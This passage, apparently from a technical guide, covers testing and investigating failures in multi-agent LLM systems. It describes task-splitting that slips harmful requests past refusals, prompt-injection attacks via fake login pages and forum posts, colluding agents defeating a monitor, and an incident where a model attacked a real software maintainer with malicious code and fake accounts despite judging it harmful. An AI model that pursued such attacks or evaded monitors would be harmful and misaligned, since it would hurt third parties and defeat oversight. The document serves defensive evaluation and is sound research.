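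The researchers tested the system in three environments. In a web browser, they gave it 100 harmful tasks, such as phishing and fraud. In a coding environment, they asked it for 160 malicious programs. On a desktop computer, they gave it 44 tasks that included harassment and forging identity documents. They also measured benign performance, the share of legitimate tasks the system completed, on 42 browser tasks, 50 coding tasks and 50 desktop tasks.

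One of the 13 configurations was a single agent with all the tools. Three used simple delegation, in which an orchestrator planned the work and one other agent carried it out, following a general goal, a detailed plan or one instruction at a time. Three were stars with two, three or four specialists. Two more were a chain and a mesh, each with four specialists. The other four were stars or meshes whose agents could also see either their own earlier reasoning or everything all the agents had done.

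Each run ended in one of four ways: the system refused while planning, an agent refused after receiving its part of the work, the agents took some harmful actions without finishing, or they completed the harmful task. The table gives the completed harmful tasks for GPT-4o, the main model, and its performance on benign browser tasks.

| Configuration | Harmful browser tasks | Benign browser tasks | Harmful coding tasks | Harmful desktop tasks |
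|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Delegation, general goal | 5% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Delegation, detailed plan | 5% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Delegation, one step at a time | 3% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
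| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser, moving from one agent to two specialists raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 10% to 38%, and refusals during planning fell from 75% to 40%. The number of benign tasks completed rose from 39 to 40 out of 42, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed both changes.

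The traces of one task show how this happened. The task was to write an email posing as a vendor to obtain confidential project details. The single agent recognised the deception and refused. In the star with four specialists, the orchestrator split the task into filling in the address, subject and text, then clicking "send". Each specialist started with an empty context and received only its own instruction, so it saw a routine browser action. The orchestrator saw the whole request and could have refused, but it didn't. None of the prompts mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's training.

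*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), which covers systems such as Claude Code and Codex, argues that a system is about as safe as its least safe agent, because one agent can mislead the rest. That is a good reason to test the weakest agent, but the whole system still needs testing. All the agents in a run by Hagag and colleagues used the same model, yet completed harm in the browser ranged from 3% to 38%.

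### Results that point the other way

Some teams were safer than the single agent. The mesh completed 7% of the harmful browser tasks, perhaps because each of its agents could see the overall goal and refuse. It also completed fewer benign tasks, but this loss was avoidable. When Hagag and colleagues gave the mesh shared memory, its performance on benign tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.6%, while it completed 8% of the harmful tasks.

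Simple delegation also reduced the share of harmful browser tasks completed, to between 3% and 5%, because the orchestrator refused more often while planning. In coding, however, the same three configurations completed more harmful tasks than the single agent. Results also differed by model. Qwen3-VL, an open model, completed 9% of the harmful browser tasks alone and as much as 23% with simple delegation.

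The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement of agents. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any configuration, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL reached 40%, and Llama 70B rose from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4 also completed almost none of the harmful coding tasks. It completed more of the harmful desktop tasks, with 11.4% alone, 15.9% with simple delegation and 6.8% with four specialists. Each of the two delegated results differs from the single-agent result by two tasks.

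The riskiest topology changed with the task. For GPT-4o, it was the star in the browser environment and the chain in the coding and desktop environments. In coding, the chain passed each request from a designer to a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. The researchers suggest this familiar order made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification to the later agents. Shared memory had no consistent effect. It lowered harm from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding mesh but raised it from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh.

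GPT-4o was tested in all 12 multi-agent configurations in each of the three environments, for a total of 36 results. The team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of them, fewer in seven, and the same number in two. A developer has reason to suspect that splitting up a job adds risk, but can't tell from the design alone whether it will. The desktop results deserve the least weight because GPT-4o completed only one of the 50 benign tasks there when working alone and none in any team, so it may have seemed safer than it was partly because it couldn't do the tasks.

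### How much of the difference could be chance

In the browser, GPT-4o completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks alone and 31 of 100 with four specialists, a difference of 21 percentage points. Another 100 tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much to expect such a difference to vary. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ separate tasks, it is:

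√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The standard error of the difference here is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100), or about 5.5 points. An approximate 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 10 to 32 points. Zero is well outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

This formula is for configurations tested on separate tasks, but both received the same 100. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the calculation should then use the difference on each task. We can't tell from the published totals how many tasks both configurations completed, but the conclusion is the same at either extreme. If the specialists completed all ten tasks that the single agent completed, the interval is 13 to 29 points. If they completed none of those ten, it is 9 to 33.

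In the desktop tests, by contrast, GPT-4o completed 2 of 44 harmful tasks alone and 4 of 44 with four specialists. The rate doubled, but with only six tasks completed in total, the difference can't be distinguished from chance. If those six had fallen at random between the two configurations, a split at least this uneven would occur about 68% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4.5% to 9.1% would require about 480 tasks per configuration.

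A ratio can hide this problem. *MADBench* (2026), a test of agents that debate one another, reports an amplification factor, which is the multi-agent rate divided by the single-agent rate. By that measure, the desktop result is 2.0 and the browser result is 3.1. Readers can't tell from these ratios that only one of the results is good evidence, so the counts should appear beside them.

The formula above relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), which works well for large samples. In small tests, the formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow, and if an attack never succeeds, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is another standard formula. If an attack fails in all of 20 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%, and if it fails in all of 100,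 from 0% to 3.7%.

Agents also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that the score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than differences between configurations did. Five runs were enough, on average, to tell configurations apart.

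Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If no arrangement had an effect, 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would have a 46% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The 21-point difference remains significant after this correction, but many smaller differences in the study would not.

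The scoring can be wrong too. Hagag and colleagues used language models as judges, then checked the judges' scores by hand. They corrected 15 scoring errors and made 20 changes to the scoring program. They later checked a tenth of the remaining logs, found discrepancies in 7%, and corrected those too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that statistical tests on raw judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo recommends having people score a sample and using those scores to correct the analysis.

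### Attacks from outside and from within

Hagag and colleagues tested only direct misuse by a user and added no safeguards such as monitors. They did not test indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory or malicious agents, so their percentages don't show how the invented company's agents would respond to a stranger's email.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) comes closer to that case. The attacker controlled only web content. Malla and Siby compared a single agent with a team of seven, using the same model, tools and tasks for both, and ran each combination of model and architecture 36 times per attack. A third of the runs used ordinary prompts, a third added security instructions, and a third added a planning step.

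In one attack, a link led to a fake login page. With GPT-5.4, the single agent gave away the user's stored password in 11% of runs and the team in 69%. With each of the other three models, both the single agent and the team gave it away in at least 92% of runs. In another attack, false advice on a forum led agents to upload the data that kept the user logged in to a shop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this worked in 6% of runs with one agent and 58% with the team. With GPT-5.2, it worked more often with one agent (75%) than with the team (47%).

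The GPT-5.2 team was not necessarily more secure. Malla and Siby read the logs and found that in 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, a mistake that would have stopped legitimate work too. They also recorded whether each run reached the attacker's content. The forum attack succeeded in 61% of all GPT-5.2 runs, but in 77% of those in which an agent had read the false advice. The 61% figure includes runs in which no agent read the advice, and those runs don't show that the team could resist the attack.

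Safeguards need the same scrutiny. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) put a compromised agent in a team of coding agents and added a monitor that checked each action. The attack succeeded on 72% of 50 tasks without the monitor and 12% with it. When two agents colluded, the attack succeeded on 30% of tasks with or without the monitor, probably because each agent's actions looked harmless separately. A company that tested the monitor only against a single compromised agent would overestimate its protection.

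*ORBIT* paired every attack test with a benign one to show how the safeguards affected ordinary work. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of benign tasks, but the agents tried again and their overall performance did not measurably fall. Another safeguard summarised tool results before the main model read them, which lowered the solve rate on programming problems by 9.2 percentage points. All the attacks used fixed templates, so the safeguards would probably do worse against an attacker who adapted to them.

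### Showing that interaction caused the failure

An attack that succeeds against a system of several agents might also have succeeded against a single agent. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction between agents can play in a security failure, and the right comparison depends on the role.

| Role of interaction | What it means | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is about as likely or severe without the interaction | A single agent with the same model, tools and task |
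| Amplified | One agent can fail this way, but interaction makes the failure more likely, widespread, lasting or harmful | The same single agent, with both rates measured |
| Composition-induced | The failure appears only when agents or steps combine | The parts separately, then together |
| Structurally multi-agent | The failure concerns a relation between agents, such as collusion or a rigged vote | The same group of agents, with only that relation changed |

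With three of the four models, a single agent gave away the password on the fake login page about as often as the team did, so the failure was inherited. With GPT-5.4, the team amplified the failure, giving away the password more often than a single agent did.

In a third attack by Malla and Siby, web pages led two agents to hand a task back and forth until the run crashed. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fits the composition-induced category because a single agent has no other agent to hand work to, so it can't fail this way. To confirm the cause, a tester could prevent the second agent from returning work to the first and see whether the run still crashes.

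Testing for collusion needs a different approach, because removing one of the two agents also removes the collusion. The tester has to keep the whole group and compare runs in which the agents can coordinate secretly with runs in which they can't.

Few published evaluations make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 cover a failure that could also happen to a single agent, but only six of the 21 include a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack worked on a team, but not whether the team made any difference. The audit also includes 36 works on failures with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of those vary the relation in question. Some works belong to both groups.

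In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents stayed fixed throughout each run. The other two allowed limited creation of new agents under one administrator. The works therefore provide little evidence about systems in which agents from other companies join and leave, or in which a compromised agent can create more agents.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different things. Suppose the invented company tests ten purchases, each involving all five agents and a false account number that arrives by email. In four purchases, the email agent and the orchestrator both repeat the number. In one of those four, the payments agent sends money to it. The attack success rate is 16% if the company counts agents that repeated the number (8 of 50), 40% if it counts purchases in which any agent did so, and 10% if it counts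 purchases in which it lost money.

The studies in this field differ just as much in what they count. Triedman and colleagues counted runs that reached the point of executing an attacker's program, while the architecture study counted harmful user requests that the agents completed. Malla and Siby counted runs in which the exact password reached the attacker's server. Including runs that leaked only part of the login details raises their rate for that attack with GPT-5.4 from 69% to 75%.

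Ranking systems by such numbers would be a mistake. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to state the unit, the event that counts as success and how they verified it, and to report benign performance separately. Researchers who claim that an attack spreads should give results for each stage, because a single final rate doesn't show whether a failed attack stopped at the first agent or just before the payment.

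### A test plan for the purchasing system

To test its own agents this way, the invented company can first build a copy of the system with a simulated mailbox, supplier register and payment service, so that no test message leaves the company and no money moves. It then defines the harmful result as a payment to an account that no employee has confirmed. Ordinary software can detect such a payment in the simulated payment record, so the test does not rely on a judge model or the agents' own reports.

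The company next writes 100 purchasing tasks, each in two versions. In the attack version, a supplier's email contains a false account number. The benign version is identical except that the number is correct. Some of the benign tasks include a genuine change of bank that an employee has confirmed, because a system that rejects every change would look secure but be useless. Requests from a dishonest employee need a separate set of tasks and a separate rate. So do malfunctions that involve no attacker, such as confusing two suppliers with similar names.

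The baseline is one agent with all eight tools. Each later test makes one change and keeps the model, the tasks and the software versions the same.

| Configuration | The one change | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | Nothing | The baseline |
| Basic star | Five agents share the work | Single agent | The effect of dividing the job |
| Star with labelled data | Software copies the account number into a separate field marked with its source | Basic star | The effect of losing the number's origin in summaries |
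| Star with a locked register | The register rejects changes that no employee has confirmed | Basic star | The effect of a control outside the models |
| Star with shared notes | All the agents can read and write one notes file | Basic star | The effect of shared memory |

Tests of single changes can't show how two changes affect each other, so the company also has to test the exact combination it plans to use.

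For every attack run, the company records how far the false number got:

1. No agent opened the email.
2. The email agent read the number but left it out or flagged it.
3. The number reached the orchestrator.
4. The payments agent tried to put it in the supplier register.
5. The register accepted it.
6. The payment service sent money to it.

Suppose two designs both lose no money in 100 attack runs. In one, the number never gets past the email agent. In the other, the payments agent tries to change the register 30 times, and the register rejects the change each time. The second design depends entirely on one control, and a mistake in that control's next update could lose the company a lot of money. If many runs end because no agent opened the email, the benign tasks should show whether the agents are simply failing to read their mail.

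Benign performance is the share of purchases in which the system orders the right goods and pays the right supplier the right amount. Before testing, the company should decide how much benign performance it will give up for security. It should also count wrongly blocked actions and the time employees spend on approvals, since a system can finish every purchase and still waste a lot of their time.

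Running each version of each task five times in the five configurations takes 5,000 runs. Repeated runs of the same purchase are not independent, so the company should average their results before comparing configurations task by task. If it runs each task only once, 100 tasks give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fraudulent payments from 10% to 25%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 tasks per configuration.

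After these fixed tests, someone should try to defeat the chosen design by rewording the emails in response to each control. The company should report those results separately, because they show how the design holds up against a more determined attacker. It should repeat the main comparisons whenever it changes the model, since the safest arrangement for one model may not be safest for another. It should also keep the full trace of every failed run, because the counts show how far a false number travelled but not which agent's mistake let it through.

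## Finding which agent and step caused a failure

Suppose a test run at the invented purchasing company ends with a payment to an account that no employee has confirmed. To find the mistake that led to it, an investigator can work through five steps:

1. Preserve the complete trace before anyone restarts the agents or edits their memory.
2. State the symptom as an observable fact.
3. Work back from the symptom to the steps that could have caused it.
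4. Replay the run with one of those steps corrected.
5. Repeat the replay, because runs vary.

Gaps in the stored traces can hide a failure altogether. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

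Investigators need to state the symptom precisely because agents often fail without an error message. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish normally. The invented company's symptom is a mismatch between two records. The payment service sent the money to one account, but the approved order belongs to a supplier with a different account.

### What a trace must record

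Many logs contain only what the agents wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that an investigator also needs to see what each agent read. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, using software that copied every request and response between the agents and their models.

Their traces contain the following information.

| What to record | What it helps an investigator find out |
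|---|---|
| The task, and each agent's prompt and tools | What each agent was supposed to do |
| The system's design and code | How the system chose which agent acted next |
| The order of the steps, and the agent behind each one | Who acted when |
| The complete input to each step | What the agent had in front of it |
| The complete output of each step | What it passed on |
| Each tool call, with its inputs, result and status | Whether the agent or the tool failed |

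Logging each agent's complete inputs makes the cause of a failure much easier to find. If the orchestrator leaves an account number out of an instruction, a log of outputs may not show whether the number was still in the orchestrator's context. Chen and colleagues examined 184 logs from an earlier collection that recorded only outputs and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

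With complete traces, an automated investigator (a language model that could browse the trace) named the right agent in 66% of the failed runs and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, those rates fell to 54% and 17%, a proportionally larger drop for the step.

A replay requires a runnable copy of the system as well as the trace. Chen and colleagues supply such a copy for each system. The invented company would also have to keep the exact model versions and copies of the notes file and supplier register as they stood when the run began.

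### From a log to a dependency graph

A log lists events in the order they happened. A dependency graph shows which earlier results each event used. The table gives both for a hypothetical chair purchase in which the money went to the wrong account.

| Step | What happened | Earlier steps it used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks for twenty chairs | None |
| 2 | The records agent looks up the budget | 1 |
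| 3 | The email agent opens a supplier's quote | 1 |
| 4 | The research agent compares prices | 1 |
| 5 | The email agent summarises the quote | 3 |
| 6 | The orchestrator picks the supplier | 2, 4, 5 |
| 7 | The orchestrator sends the payments agent the supplier's name and account number | 5, 6 |
| 8 | The payments agent edits the supplier register | 7 |
| 9 | The payment service sends the money | 7, 8 |

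The first two columns are the log. In it, the price comparison sits between the opening of the quote and the summary, although it contributed to neither. The third column turns the log into a graph. If each link also records what information passed along it, the investigator can follow the account number back from step 9 through steps 8, 7, 5 and 3. The investigator can rule out the budget and the price comparison, because neither supplied an account number.

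*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the search for a failure's cause. The software finds the step where the failure became visible and traces back to every step that fed into it. A language model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where someone corrected it. A separate search looks for loops where agents repeat an action without progress, since these failures may not involve any wrong information to trace. Together, the two searches produce at most four candidates.

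A model that infers the graph after a run can add links that never existed. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find faulty steps using a graph that linked each step to the next. Replacing those links with dependencies inferred by a large language model lowered accuracy at finding the faulty step by about six percentage points on both programming and mathematics tasks. The invented company would do better to have its delivery software record the links during the run, using the same source labels that help to stop false account numbers.

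### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. Researchers call the one that caused the failure the "decisive error", and *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it.

Let *τ* be the record of a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) equal 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Let *τ*′ be the run that results from replacing that mistake with a correct action, keeping everything before it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0. If several mistakes meet this condition, only the earliest counts as decisive.

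In the chair purchase, the company could have avoided the loss if the email agent had marked the account number as unconfirmed at step 5, or if the orchestrator had left the number out at step 7 and told the payments agent to use the existing register entry. Both mistakes pass the test, so the decisive error is the email agent's, the earlier of the two.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule, under which a different agent can be to blame. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and treat a run as recoverable while a later agent is still responsible for catching the mistake. If the orchestrator was responsible for comparing account numbers with the register, the decisive error would be its failure to do so at step 7. An investigator therefore has to establish which agents are responsible for checking before assigning blame. Scores from studies that use different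 rules also measure slightly different things.

### Replaying the run

The formal definition compares one failed run with one corrected run, but the corrected run may succeed by luck. The investigator therefore also needs to restart the same run from the same point with the mistake left in, as a control.

Suppose the invented company replays the purchase five times with step 5 corrected and five times without the correction, and the right supplier gets the money in four of the corrected runs and one of the others. If the correction had no effect, a split at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. With ten replays of each kind, a split at least as favourable as eight corrected runs to two others would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The investigator should change only one step at a time, as in the comparisons between whole systems, and run every replay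 against a simulated mailbox and payment service.

The correction also has to be realistic. Typing the right account number into step 8 would fix the payment but would show only that the payment depends on the number. A correction at step 5 should replace the email agent's summary with one that a competent agent could have written from the same email.

### Naming the kind of failure

When dozens of runs have failed, it helps to sort them by type before replaying any. A common classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, and its dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled traces. The examples in the table come from the invented company.

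| Group | One of its failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The employee sets a limit of €3,000, and the orchestrator orders chairs for €4,000 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | The records agent reports that a supplier's contract has ended, and the orchestrator orders from that supplier anyway |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | The orchestrator checks the amount but not the account, and reports that the payment is correct |

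To check the definitions, three people independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the sample is small. Cemri and colleagues also built an automatic annotator from a language model. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), it reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against expert labels.

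Later work suggests people don't always agree so closely. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software engineering backgrounds sorted failures into four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on a related scale. All three picked the same failing point in the run 74% of the time, and at least two did 96% of the time. A company with only one person reading its traces will not see this disagreement.

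A failure mode can also appear in a run without causing it to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, so it is a good place to start looking. Step repetition was common in both groups, at 71% and 59%, which suggests that agents often repeat themselves in ordinary work. The invented company should label some successful runs too, or it may waste time on harmless behavior.

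A fairly small sample of failed runs is enough to find the broad types of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 11 broad ones. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 11 broad types but only 81% of the detailed ones, and even samples of 500 contained only 95% of the detailed types. The rarest included agents refusing to revise an answer and agents misreading a tool's output.

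MAST also fits some systems better than others. It is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep a private context, as agents from different companies do under A2A. Three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in these systems. Some failures in these systems have no MAST counterpart, such as when agents never discover another agent's useful capability.

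### Automating the search

Reading traces by hand takes a long time. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts identify the decisive agent and step in each. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. Nobody replayed the runs, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have achieved.

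Who&When was the first benchmark for automated failure attribution. Of its 184 logs, 126 come from automatically generated teams of agents and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and four specialist agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive error. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged mistaken. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the error and repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table averages the results over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the task.

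| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare how all the agents behaved, but it was worse than a random choice at finding the step. Reading step by step was slightly better at finding the step, although the model often stopped too early to name the right agent. Combining the two methods raised the share of decisive steps found in the Magentic-One logs to 12.3%, from 7.9% with step-by-step reading alone. The model first read the whole log to name an agent, then read only that agent's steps. This used more tokens than any single method.

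Halving looks efficient, because a log of 64 steps takes only six judgements (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). The weakness is that one wrong judgement discards the half containing the error, and the method never returns to it. If each judgement is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right with probability

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

So a method that is right nine times out of ten at each stage finds the step only about half the time. To find it 90% of the time, the method would have to be right about 98% of the time at each stage. On the Magentic-One logs, halving found the right step in 6.9% of cases. If every log had 64 steps, that score would mean each judgement was right only about 64% of the time.

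Length made every method worse. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three found almost none of the decisive steps.

The methods were more useful for approximate answers. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time, which would save an investigator some reading. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures across the whole set. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual answers were wrong.

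### How the scores have changed

Newer methods do much better, though the best scores come from favourable conditions.

| Work | Test logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220 complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with replay | 220 complete traces | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, August 2026 | 790 runs from systems seen in training | 81.0% | 63.3% |
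| The same model, without retraining | Who&When | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| The same model, advising DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, Magentic-One logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The two figures for Zhang and colleagues come from different methods, so no single method achieved both.

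The highest accuracy in the table for finding the step, 63.3%, comes from a model trained on 3,208 failed runs from the same collection. Its accuracy fell to 20.1% on Who&When, which was not in its training data. But when Jiang and colleagues gave its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, that model's accuracy at finding the step rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. A company with a new system should expect results closer to these lower figures than to 63.3%.

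Liao and colleagues report the best step scores on both parts of Who&When among the methods they compared. On the 58 Magentic-One logs, their method identified the correct step in two more logs than the previous best method. Their two results add up to 82 correct steps across all 184 logs, about level with the 80 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its adviser. Both approaches still miss more than half of the decisive steps.

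Replay helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues had an agent restart runs from suspected steps and test what changed, which raised the number of decisive steps it found from 67 to 73 out of 220. It could test only the candidates it had already picked, so replay could not reveal a decisive step that the agent had overlooked.

Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One traces that Chen and colleagues collected, accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when it occurred in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until the work based on it fails. Investigators who use one of these tools should therefore reread the opening steps themselves.

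Most of these scores come from models such as GPT-4o that are no longer the strongest, and a better model may raise them. But Liao and colleagues found that their method did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o. *MAESTRO* also found that different models can attribute a failure to different causes when given the same information. For now, the output of these tools is best treated as a list of steps to replay.

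### Telling an attack from a malfunction

The type of failure doesn't show whether someone caused it on purpose. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for multi-agent software, matched MAST's failure modes with attacks and hallucination, in which a model makes something up. Task derailment, where agents drift away from their goal, can result from direct or indirect prompt injection, false information planted in memory, or hallucination. Several other modes can also result from either an attack or hallucination.

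Tracing the wrong information back to where it first appeared is more helpful. The table continues the hypothetical chair purchase example and lists four places where the wrong account number might first appear.

| First appearance | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| An incoming email | Fraud, or a mistake by the supplier | Call the supplier on a number the company already had |
| Another supplier's entry in the register | An agent confused the two suppliers | Replay with names that are easy to tell apart |
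| The orchestrator's message, with no earlier source | The orchestrator made the number up | Replay with the correct number in a separate field |
| A saved note | An earlier run put it there | Find the trace of the run that wrote the note |

If the number came from an email, the investigator can replay the purchase, changing only the false number to the correct one. If the payments then go to the right account, the email caused the failure. Otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a note an attacker planted months before.

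Replays can't show intent, because a supplier's typing error would have the same effect as a fraudster's lie. Evidence of intent must come from outside the run. The supplier may say it never sent the email, or the bank may find the account belongs to a stranger. Earlier emails with the same number but different wording would suggest someone was refining an attempt. Text that addresses a language model, or that a human reader would not see, is also unlikely to be accidental. Until the company knows the intent, it should treat the case as an attack, since an attacker can try again.

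### A worked investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an unusually thorough investigation of this kind in October 2026. It examined the conduct of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, rather than a breakdown between agents, but its method of testing causes applies to both.

In a security exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.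 In the worst of these runs, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code.

In the trace, the model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model.

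The researchers restarted the run at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. To save space in the context window, the software running the exercise regularly replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They tried different combinations of these edits and averaged the results. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator with no internet access answered all the model's tool calls, so the replays could not harm anyone.

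With about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the attack, because the added information changed the model's answers but not its actions.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Attacks fell sharply, to 3 of 25 runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30% (the Wilson interval). The researchers note that such a rule would normally appear in the developer's or user's instructions, where it might have more effect.

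The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to the cause. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, although a human developer who uses a coding assistant would have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the answers of every model they tested for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. An investigator who relied on the recorded reasoning would have blamed a mistaken belief and stopped investigating.

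The researchers repeated the replays with other models. Six of the seven tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

A replay can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they suspect this was partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. If the invented company's simulated mailbox looked artificial, its agents might behave well in a replay but differently with real suppliers.

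The replays showed what did and did not change the model's behavior, but not how it came to behave that way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

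## Containing a failure and repairing the system

A full investigation can take weeks, and the hypothetical purchasing company can't let its agents keep paying suppliers in the meantime. Once it finds a payment to an account that no employee has confirmed, it has to stop the failure from spreading (containment). Undoing what has already changed (recovery) usually takes longer.

### The order of work

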